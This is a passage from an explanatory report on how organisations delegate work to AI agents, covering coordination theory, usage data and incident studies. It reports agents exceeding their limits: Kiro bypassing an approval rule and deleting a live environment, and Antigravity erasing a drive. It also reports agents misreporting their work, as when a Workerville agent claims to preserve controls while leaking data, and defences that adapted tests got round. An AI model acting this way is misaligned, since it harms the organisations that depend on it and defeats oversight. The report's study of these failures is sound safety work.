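Interdependence is easier to use in a forecast if there is a definite test for it. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) takes one from research on computer systems that spread work over many machines. A task is monotonic if new information can add to earlier conclusions but never invalidate them. Under an established theorem, machines can do a task correctly without coordinating if and only if it is monotonic. Ju applies this theorem to groups of agents.

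In symbols, let *H*<sub>1</sub> be everything that has happened so far and *H*<sub>2</sub> a longer history that begins with *H*<sub>1</sub>. Obs(*H*) is the set of acceptable outcomes after history *H*, and *o* ≼ *o′* means that outcome *o′* keeps or extends outcome *o*. The task is monotonic if, for every such pair of histories,

$$o \in \text{Obs}(H_1) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } o' \in \text{Obs}(H_2) \text{ with } o \preceq o'$$

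Suppose five agents each write a report on a different regional market. Each new report adds to the collection without making any earlier report wrong, so the task is monotonic. Now suppose two agents share a budget of £100,000 and each commits £60,000. Either commitment would be acceptable alone, but together they exceed the budget, so the agents have to coordinate.

Ju shows that, under his definitions, pooled work is monotonic, and so is sequential work if each step receives the previous step's output in the right order. Feedback makes a task non-monotonic if a reviewer can reject earlier work, but not if the reviewer only adds comments, which leave that work valid. The same distinction applies to reciprocal work.

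For people who do not want to prove theorems, Ju offers five questions:

- Do the parts of the task draw on a shared, limited pool?
- Does a rule require that something be absent?
- Can one agent's output make another's acceptable output wrong?
- Does the correctness of one output depend on the specific content of another?
- Can all the outputs always be combined into a valid result?

The agents need to coordinate if the answer to any of the first four questions is yes. They do not need to if all four answers are no and the answer to the last question is yes.

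The questions can reveal a danger in very routine work. Suppose a supplier accidentally sends the same invoice twice, and two agents each receive a copy. Both find a matching order and delivery, and both release the payment. Each match looks correct alone, but the rule requires the absence of any earlier payment for the delivery. The agents therefore need a shared record that prevents a second payment. Ju regards missing a hidden constraint like this as the most dangerous mistake in using the test, because the task looks safe to split up.

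### How much work needs coordination?

Ju classified 65 workflows, each involving two to five agents, from a standard catalogue of business processes. He judged 48 of them (74%) to be monotonic. Nine of those 48 need their steps done in order. The other 17 workflows all involve dividing up a limited resource, such as money, staff or stock. He judged all the workflows in risk and compliance to be monotonic, but only 57% of those in finance, where departments often compete for the same budget.

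Ju then used a language model to classify 13,417 tasks from O\*NET, and it rated 42% as monotonic. The share ranged from 32% in management to 52% in the sciences. O\*NET describes the work of individuals, so the ratings depend on the model's assumptions about how several agents might divide each task. In trials on the 65 workflows, language models' labels closely matched Ju's, but that only shows they can reproduce his judgement.

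The labels also depend on how the work is divided. When Ju divided ten of the workflows in another reasonable way, three changed category. A product review became non-monotonic when later reviewers could reject earlier decisions. Allocating an investment budget became monotonic when each division received a fixed sum in advance. So the test mainly shows where a firm should change the arrangement, rather than revealing a permanent property of the task. For example, if two purchasing agents share a £100,000 budget, giving each its own £50,000 limit stops them from overspending it together.

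### Ten tasks with and without coordination

Ju also ran ten tasks with teams of three to five agents. In one condition, a coordinating agent assigned the work, reviewed the results and resolved conflicts. In the other, each agent received only its own part of the task, and a program joined the outputs. Agents working on sequential tasks still passed their results to the next agent. Ju ran each task ten times with each of three models. The table gives the share of valid results without coordination.

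| Task | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy plan, software specifications, security audit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Marketing content | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Product review in stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passing support tickets to specialists | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Budget, software backlog, production schedule, staff numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row contains the four non-monotonic tasks, each run separately. They failed every time without coordination, and the coordinating agent largely fixed this. The difference is unsurprising because all four tasks have a numerical cap. In one, five departments request staff and the total must not exceed 25. If nobody compares the requests, their total can easily exceed the cap, however capable the agents are. The experiment did not test other kinds of non-monotonic task, such as spotting a duplicate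 invoice.

A better model may not fix this sort of failure, since the strongest of the three models did no better on the capped tasks than the weakest. Coordination used 2.3 to 4.4 times as much text processing, which gives firms a reason to skip it, and they would not see the danger from an agent's success when working alone.

### The same task in a different workplace

Even when an agent has everything it needs, its behaviour can depend on what its boss and colleagues tell it. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Workerville*, tested this by giving agents the same 210 workplace tasks in 16 settings. The tasks included financial operations, software support and scheduling. Three things varied between settings:

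- The supervisor. A simulated user either encouraged caution and proper approval, stayed neutral, or pressed for immediate action.
- The peers. Other agents either warned against unsafe requests, stayed neutral, or recommended shortcuts.
- The memory. The agent's stored notes either described careful work that had gone well, were mixed, or contained resentment and precedents for acting first.

The researchers tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 Plus, DeepSeek V3.2 and Tencent's HY-3. An AI judge then looked for three unsafe outcomes: disclosing protected information, carrying out a harmful or unauthorised operation, and quietly delivering less than the task required. The judge agreed with human reviewers on at least 95% of the test cases for each outcome.

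The table shows how often each outcome occurred, on average, when one factor changed from supportive to adverse and the other two stayed neutral.

| Factor | Disclosure | Harmful operation | Deficient work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4.3% → 51.1% | 4.0% → 49.9% | 26.2% → 61.0% |
| Peers | 2.2% → 23.6% | 4.5% → 52.0% | 27.2% → 61.3% |
| Memory | 3.5% → 40.3% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 23.0% → 56.4% |

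Each of the nine changes had an effect in the same direction for every model. The adverse settings did harm, and the supportive ones helped. With all three factors neutral, agents disclosed protected information in 16.5% of the relevant runs. Protective peers reduced this to 2.4%, and a cautious memory reduced it to 3.7%.

The results could differ widely. In one pair of runs, Qwen had to coordinate the release of a set of documents without disclosing internal notes. With protective peers, it sent short status updates and withheld the documents until it could verify the approval. With adverse peers, it ran a disclosure procedure at each of its five steps, sending five emails outside the organisation and transferring 600 units to a temporary address, while claiming that it was preserving controls.

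### How far do these results apply to real offices?

Luo and colleagues compare the adverse supervisor with abusive bosses in studies of human workers. Besides treating the agent badly, this supervisor asked it to act before getting approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. The adverse peers and memories also encouraged specific unsafe actions. The experiment therefore shows that agents often follow bad instructions and examples. It does not show how they would respond to a manager who is merely rude or in a hurry, although real managers presumably ask for speed much more often than they ask an agent to disclose restricted material.

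Even so, the result matters for organisations where many people can message an agent. A payments agent might receive a demand to act immediately from a busy manager or from a criminal posing as one. In the published examples, even the neutral setting includes an outsider asking for confidential material and an impostor claiming that approvals can wait, which may help explain why the neutral disclosure rate was as high as 16.5%.

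Disclosure averaged 60.1% when two of the three factors were adverse but 50.3% when all three were, so the effects were not additive. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third adverse influence may be redundant or may conflict with the others, but they did not test this. Protective peers only slightly offset an adverse supervisor, reducing disclosure from 50.4% to 44.1%.

Surprisingly, adding a supportive supervisor and protective peers to an adverse memory raised disclosure from 42.4% to 52.0%. About 30% of the possible comparisons are missing, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. But it is a reason not to assume that supportive colleagues will make up for an agent's adverse memory.

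The exact rates are unlikely to apply to other agents. Each model attempted each task once in each setting, and each episode lasted only five steps. Five of the six models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The effect of an adverse supervisor also varied widely by model. It raised the share of runs with any unsafe outcome from 30.0% to 74.8% for GPT-5.2, but only from 12.9% to 21.4% for HY-3.

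### Eight thousand simulated tasks

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* also varies the organisation while holding the tasks fixed, but most of its results come from calculations rather than observations of agents. It compares seven ways of organising agents, including a single agent, a chain of specialists, a manager with subordinates and a committee, on each of 8,000 artificial tasks. Its main measure is efficiency, which rises with work quality and the chance of success and falls with cost.

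In the simulation, an adaptive system that chose a different arrangement for each task scored 24.2, a single agent 12.8 and a committee 0.1. Agents that shared a memory also did well, while chains and hierarchies did worse than a single agent.

These rankings follow largely from the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that information is harder to pass between agents when tasks are ambiguous and closely connected, that checking helps more when tasks are easy to verify, and that risky tasks take more effort to govern. An arrangement with many handovers will therefore rank poorly on ambiguous, closely connected tasks.

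The paper's small test with real models suggests the opposite. Across 12 runs of each arrangement with commercial models, a single agent scored 81.4 for efficiency, compared with 53.6 for the adaptive system and 45.1 for shared memory. Part of this gap arises because the measure penalises handovers. But the single agent also succeeded in all 12 runs, while the chain of specialists succeeded in only ten. With weaker open models, the single agent succeeded in four of eight runs and each of the other arrangements in five. These differences are too small to show which arrangement is best, and none of these figures measures harm.

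Workerville is much better evidence than the simulation for predicting safety because real models chose the actions, although its offices were artificial.

### Which features improve on routineness?

Workerville provides the strongest evidence that being routine is not enough to make a task safe to delegate. Each task was equally routine in all 16 settings, yet the rate of unsafe outcomes varied by tens of percentage points, which no score based on the task alone could have predicted. A forecaster cannot tell from a job description who will send the agent messages or what its memory will contain, so they have to examine the particular workplace.

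Ju's question about whether new information can overturn finished work is easier to answer in advance. The answer also doesn't depend on how routine the task is. Ju classifies assigning replacement products from a limited stock as needing coordination, even though it sounds routine. Analysing competitors takes more judgement, but several agents can do it separately. The question is most useful when several agents, or agents and people, act at the same time. It also identifies work that someone may later need to undo, which is especially dangerous when the action is irreversible.

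Accounting for scattered information and divided authority would probably also improve forecasts of which tasks can be safely delegated. These two factors would help explain why Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found so few fully delegable tasks even in routine office jobs. The evidence is weaker for timing and changing conditions, which none of these experiments isolated.

How much each feature adds to a forecast is still unknown, because none of these studies rated the same tasks for both routineness and organisational difficulty and compared how well each rating predicted agents' failures. For now, a forecaster can use the features to decide what to ask. Before delegating invoice matching, the payments office should ask whether two agents could pay for the same delivery. Before delegating changes to bank details, it should ask who can write to the agent and whether the agent can reach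 anyone who knows the true account number.

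## Where do organisations use agents now, and did the theories foresee it?

Perrow's grid suggests that organisations would delegate routine office work first. Bresnahan and Catalini instead suggest they would start with work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to find. Usage records can test these predictions, though most come from companies that sell agents. These records show which tasks organisations delegate but not whether delegating them is safe, since a firm could delegate a task for years before its first serious loss.

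### How many organisations use agents?

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Anthropic's model, Claude. Interviewees often said the most valuable uses involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This fits Bresnahan's view that firms change whole systems of production, but the interviews can't show how common agents are because every company was already a customer.

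The consultancy McKinsey surveyed a wider range of organisations. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, whereas Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 86% of organisations were deploying them for production code. The wording probably explains part of the gap, since a firm can deploy an agent on one project without scaling it.

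Usage records are more precise. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, 17.3% of active users with an organisational account used Codex at least once, compared with fewer than 1% of those with a personal account and almost everyone at OpenAI. The researchers also measured how much of the text that OpenAI's products wrote for each worker came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. These are the figures for organisations other than OpenAI:

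| Type of worker | Codex's share for the average user | Codex's share of all text for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 26.8% | 88.3% |
| Data and analytics staff | 15.2% | not given |
| Legal staff | 1.9% | 17.6% |

The two columns differ because a few heavy users account for most of the text. Suppose nine engineers each get 1,000 words from ChatGPT and the tenth gets 91,000 from Codex. Codex's share of each engineer's text averages 10%, but it produced 91% of the group's text. By either measure, engineers used the agent far more than lawyers did.

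### Nearly a million actions

The most detailed evidence on what agents do comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most.

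About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

Claude itself made these judgements. It also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 that it could do substantial harm. A second score, for autonomy, was low if the agent was following explicit instructions and high if it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. These groups are among those with the highest risk or autonomy:

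| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Claude had no strict criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring how dangerous each one is. Claude also couldn't distinguish real actions from simulations or tests. The cryptocurrency trades may have been simulations, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions, such as planting code to steal passwords, were security tests.

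The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

Counting actions also exaggerates the share of work that takes many steps. If a coding job takes 100 actions and a customer refund takes five, coding would account for 95% of agents' actions at a firm that delegated equal numbers of each. For the same reason, the 0.8% figure can understate the share of jobs that include an irreversible action. An agent might take 99 reversible actions to prepare a reply to a customer and then send it, which Anthropic counts as irreversible. Every such job would include an irreversible action, but these would make up only 1% of the agent's actions.

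The sample covers only Anthropic's customers, not the whole economy, and dates from late 2025 and early 2026. But software also dominates the use of Codex, a rival product. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a website where developers store code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

### How much do people let agents decide?

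Human involvement falls as work becomes more complex. In the February study, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when a task has many steps.

Experience changes how people supervise agents. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and intervening when needed. This approach may work less well outside software, where checking the output often takes as much expertise as producing it.

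The June 2026 Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, rated Claude's autonomy by type of output (Anthropic, 2026). Claude had the least autonomy in calculations, translations and answers to questions, and the most in making apps, websites, games and presentations. The scale measures how many choices a task leaves open, and a calculation leaves almost none. A low score therefore does not mean that people distrust Claude with arithmetic, even though the ranking looks at first like the opposite of what Perrow's grid suggests.

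The same index shows that autonomy also depends on the product. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in Anthropic's chat and office products but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code had more autonomy even when the products used the same model. A forecast based only on the task would miss this difference.

### Ability and use

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Researchers give an agent tasks of different lengths and fit a curve that relates length to the chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

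*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

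People ask for less than this, but their requests are growing quickly. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that individual Codex users requested. The share of users who requested more than eight hours of work in a single task at least once a month rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These figures don't show whether Codex completed the tasks, and they come from a small sample of personal accounts.

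A long time horizon doesn't mean an agent can safely do a week of office work. The main tests in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They don't require knowledge of an organisation's history or negotiation with colleagues, so they would miss most of the difficulty in working out service dates after a merger. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

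A 50% success rate is low for unsupervised work, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks. The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to its horizon, an agent based on GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm could delegate the tasks on which the agent always succeeded if it could identify them, but the time horizon alone doesn't show which they are or how much damage a failure would do.

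Estimates for long tasks are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

The November update also included tasks that require more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research institute Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

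Even where agents can do a task, people may not have time to supervise them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the study for *Fortune* in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Few firms use agents as heavily as Anthropic, but its experience supports Catalini's argument that checking becomes the bottleneck as agents get cheaper.

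### Which theories fit?

Routineness was a poor predictor of where organisations use agents. Software engineering is non-routine by Autor and colleagues' 2003 definition, because nobody can write down all the rules for designing a program. Yet it accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, while finance, which includes routine work such as invoice matching, accounted for a few per cent at most. In January 2026, Anthropic found that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to require more education than those in the economy as a whole.

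Perrow's grid gives no reason to expect organisations to delegate engineering work before routine work. It does better on how they delegate software work, most of which arguably belongs to his engineering type, with many exceptions but known ways of resolving them. The forecast for that type was delegation with escalation, and Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

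Exposure scores did better because they were high for work with text and code. But they were also high for most other well-paid office work, so they can't explain why lawyers used Codex so much less than engineers.

The effort needed to check work and the ease of undoing mistakes fit the pattern best. A developer can run a program's tests in minutes and restore the previous version if a change goes wrong. Agrawal and colleagues deserve particular credit for using Bresnahan's work in 2020, before coding agents were common, to predict early adoption in modular organisations where errors do little harm. Catalini and colleagues published their condition in 2026, when developers were already clearly the heaviest users, so for software it is more an explanation than a forecast.

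There is some weaker evidence from scientific research. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, but data analysis made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysing it. A researcher can rerun an analysis in an afternoon, whereas it may take years to learn whether an idea was good. But an analysis can run without errors and still give a wrong answer, so it isn't always easy to check.

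### Cases that don't fit

The clearest counterexample is OpenAI's own staff. In January 2026, legal and recruiting employees there hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of the text they got from OpenAI's products, and within another month about 75%. According to Johnston and colleagues, use grew because the tools had improved and OpenAI had run training sessions and encouraged every department to use them. Legal work remained hard to check throughout, since a badly drafted clause can go unnoticed until there is a dispute.

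This is less of a problem for the theory if lawyers read everything Codex wrote, because an agent that drafts a contract for a lawyer to revise can do less harm than one that sends the contract to the other side. The figures measure how much text Codex produced, not how much of it people used without reading.

Bresnahan's conditions suggest delegating invoice matching early, but finance made up very little of Anthropic's sample. This may be because each match takes few actions, so counting actions understates how much matching agents do. Ordinary accounting software may also already handle much of this work, and checking each match may cost more than it is worth.

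Organisations also use agents for routine office work. In September 2025, Anthropic found that businesses building their own systems on Claude used it more for office and administrative tasks than users of its chat product did. In 77% of business uses, people handed over the task with little further involvement, compared with about half of chat uses. Perrow's forecast may therefore be partly right about what firms automate, though it is wrong about which work dominates.

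### Other reasons why software came first

Developers may simply have been the first to try agents. They build these tools, and OpenAI originally designed Codex for them. If so, other workers should catch up as they gain experience, and there are signs that they are. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported in June that knowledge workers outside software made up about 20% of users and that their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as developers'. The rapid change among OpenAI's lawyers also supports this explanation.

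Agents may also be better at coding because they have had more training on it. The internet contains a lot of code, and AI developers can train models by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests. This explanation is hard to separate from the one that code is easy to check, because the same tests help firms check an agent's work and help AI companies train the agent. A firm might choose a coding agent because it codes well, without considering how much work it takes to check the code.

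Access to information is another possible reason. A coding agent can usually reach all the files it needs, while an agent working out service dates may need a document that only a former employee has. But much legal work is digital too, so access can't be the whole explanation.

Comparing people in the same job helps separate some of these causes. Codex produced about 75% of the text for the average legal employee at OpenAI but 1.9% for the average one elsewhere. The work is broadly similar and both groups could use OpenAI's models, so much of the gap must come from the workplace, including training, access to files and what managers expect. Easy checking may explain which occupation started first, but not how far each firm has gone.

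Researchers could test whether checking and reversibility matter in their own right by comparing tasks within software engineering. A developer can easily discard a change to a copy of a program, but an error in a live application may affect customers before anyone reverses it. In both cases the user is a developer, the work is digital, and the model was trained on plenty of code. If developers let agents act alone much more often on copies than on live applications, early adoption and training data could not explain the difference. Anthropic's autonomy score is lower for releasing fixes to live applications (4.8) than for checking that systems are working (8.0), as expected if checking and reversibility matter. But these are different kinds of task, and Anthropic chose them as extreme examples.

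## Which limits on an agent's authority work, and which have failed?

Organisations can limit an agent's authority in many ways, such as giving it a copy of a program instead of the live application. Some limits are only instructions, such as a sentence in the prompt telling the agent not to touch the live database, and the agent can misread or disregard them. Others are technical, such as a login that doesn't open the live database. The agent can't disregard these, but it may take some other action that they don't cover.

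### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) gave an early account of how narrow tasks could make powerful AI safer. Many AI safety researchers feared that a highly capable system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler replied that AI could instead provide services, each performing tasks "of bounded scope and duration". A system whose only goal is to translate a sentence gains nothing by acquiring resources, and training for efficiency should discourage the wasted effort.

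Translation also shows that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. A good translator has to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, but the system still only takes in text and returns text. Drexler concluded that developers could limit what a system does without restricting its knowledge. They could also control what information it receives and what it retains between tasks, even if they don't understand how it works inside.

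Today's agents fit only part of this account. Fixing a bug is about as bounded a task as translating a page, but a coding agent may have tools that can delete a database. Drexler's argument about wasted effort doesn't help here, because in most of the incidents below the agent did the damage while trying to finish its task. An organisation therefore has to limit how an agent can do a task as well as the task itself. Drexler similarly proposed restricting which other services a system can call on and monitoring which ones it tries to use. He also acknowledged that a world of AI services would still carry plenty of risk.

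### How each limit reduces the expected loss

*Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) compares agents with employees and outside suppliers. Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, recommends delegating tasks that are "bounded, observable, reversible, and supported by objective checks", and keeping final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions with people. He wants tighter technical controls for agents than for staff because an agent can make thousands of changes in less time than a person takes to make one.

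Different controls affect different parts of the expected loss: the number of actions (*N*), the chance of a harmful error (*p*), the chance that nobody catches it in time (*u*) and the average loss (*L*).

| Limit | Example from the payments office | Main effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can read bank details but not change them | Cuts *N* to zero for some actions | A login allows more than anyone realised |
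| Spending cap | The agent can pay a new account at most £5,000 | Lowers *L* | Many small payments add up |
| Approval gate | A clerk approves each change of bank details | Lowers *u* | The clerk approves without looking |
| Separation of duties | The agent prepares payments and a clerk releases them | Lowers *u* | The agent acquires both roles |
| Reversible actions | The bank holds payments overnight | Lowers *u* and *L* | Another route skips the delay |
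| Operating domain | The agent handles only established British suppliers | Lowers *N* and *p* | The agent doesn't notice an unfamiliar case |

Narrow permissions interfere least with an agent's work when they block access it doesn't need. An agent that only matches invoices doesn't need to change bank details, so the office loses nothing by preventing it from doing so. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31. An agent that could search but not buy would have returned a list.

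A spending cap can reduce losses even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. In the invented figures for bank details, the office expects 0.2 uncaught errors a year at £100,000 each, an expected loss of £20,000 a year. If it pays no more than £5,000 in total to a changed account until the supplier confirms by phone that the money has arrived, the expected loss falls to £1,000. The cap has to apply to the total, since an agent with a limit of £5,000 per payment could make 20 such payments in a minute.

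Separation of duties matters most when one party could otherwise hide a mistake. At Barings, a British bank, Nick Leeson controlled both trading and the back office that processed the trades, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him. His concealed losses brought down the bank in 1995. Spinellis notes that the inquiry blamed managers who had failed to understand the work, separate the duties and act on warnings, rather than delegation itself. An agent that could change bank details, release payments and write the log would be in a similar position. Even an innocent error in the first step would pass through the other two without anyone else seeing it.

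Approval rules can also fail when an agent inherits a person's access. Amazon required two people to sign off changes to its live systems, but in December 2025 its coding agent Kiro bypassed the rule because it had an engineer's elevated access. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Kiro was fixing a bug and chose to delete and recreate the environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

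An undo feature protects an organisation only if every way of taking the action keeps the data needed to reverse it. In one reported case, a user wanted Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files. The agent instead deleted the contents of an entire drive partition, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

### Waymo's operating domain

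Limiting an agent to a defined operating domain can work, as driverless cars show. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver only in places and conditions that the company has chosen. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

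A crash rate per mile is much better evidence than a list of crashes, even though Waymo did the analysis itself. But the rate covers driving inside the operating domain, and most of those miles were presumably uneventful. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets.

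This kind of limit let Waymo withdraw from freeways without shutting down. Its weakness is that what falls inside the limit can change. A freeway that is inside the domain in the morning may be under construction at night, and the car has to detect that. An office agent that handles only British suppliers faces the same problem if one of them sells its business to a foreign company. The supplier's name and invoices may look the same, while the tax rules and the bank account change.

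### What the incident records contain

Three research teams published collections of incidents in autumn 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records, compiled by searching 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories and court records, and merging duplicates. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a catalogue for which AI agents searched the web and checked each report against the most detailed source they could open. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started from two public databases of AI incidents and read the source reports to decide which incidents to include.

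| | Agent Incident Registry | ROGUE-AI | Wang, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to September 2026 | January 2025 to October 2026 | 2016 to June 2026 |
| Starting material | 602 candidates | 253 incidents | 3,754 database records |
| Final set | 487 | 199 | 695 |
| Includes attacks that researchers only demonstrated | Yes | Yes | No |

The totals can't be compared directly because the teams counted different things. The largest set includes chatbots, voice assistants and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In 65% of its incidents, a person was involved in every action the system took.

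A raw count of incidents is also a poor guide to damage. The registry has 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or reports of security flaws, and only five of them involved real harm. The other 202 records cover real-world attacks and failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved real harm.

ROGUE-AI lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker increased much less, from 50 to 59. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 caused real-world harm, and nearly all the rest came from AI companies' own tests.

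Altogether, 72 of the catalogue's incidents caused harm in the wild. These were the most common causes:

- Wrong target (23 incidents). The agent acted on the wrong system, file, recipient or amount.
- Unchecked authority (21). It took a drastic action that an organisation would normally make a person confirm, or would limit.
- Goal overreach (10). It went beyond its task.
- Disregard of an instruction (7). It broke an explicit rule from its user.

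Better obedience would therefore have prevented only a minority of these incidents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may be following its instructions as it understands them. Narrow permissions could prevent many errors of the first kind, and approval gates or caps could prevent many of the second. The labels are somewhat uncertain because language models assigned them, and a second labelling gave the same cause for 55 of the 72 incidents.

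### Do approval gates reduce harm?

The registry offers only weak evidence that approval gates prevent harm. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 8% of those with an approval gate involved real harm, compared with 54% of those with a fully autonomous agent. But 23 of the 25 records with a gate were demonstrations or reported flaws, which hardly ever involve harm whatever the agent's autonomy, and the other two both involved harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to autonomy.

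The registry can't show which other limits work either. The sources don't establish what happened to the safeguards in 390 of the 487 records, and the researchers could not fill in the field for the agent's access to tools in any record. They also disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe several ways an approval step can fail. An agent may skip it, it may not cover the one action that matters, or people may come to approve everything. In 60 of their incidents, someone could see a failure but had no chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those involved agents with high autonomy. The researchers don't claim that autonomous agents fail more often, because their records don't include how many agents of each kind were in use.

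### Running the incidents again

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents in simulation, some more than once, producing 108 tests. Each test contained the hazard identified as the cause in the original report, and nearly all had a matched version without it. Five models attempted the task in each version, and a program checked whether harm had occurred.

The five models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. At least one of them did harm in 57 of the 108 tests. In 39 of the other 51, models did harm only when the researchers used older or weaker ones or revised the test, so some of the reported mistakes may already be out of date. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 tests it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same tests.

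The researchers also tried various defences. The table adds up the results for all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions when the test was adapted to get round the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or an AI monitor | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Restricted tools, logins or spending | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
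| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Restrictions on what an agent could do worked well until the hazard changed, though the comparison is rough because the researchers tried each defence on a different set of incidents. Many of the failed restrictions identified actions by their form, so a differently worded action with the same effect got through. A login that can't reach the live database doesn't have this weakness, but the results don't separate logins from the other restrictions.

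Confirmation had a perfect record partly because the simulated user never got tired and approved only what the task required. Confirmation also lowered the completion rate of one model, GPT-5.6-luna, which finished 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

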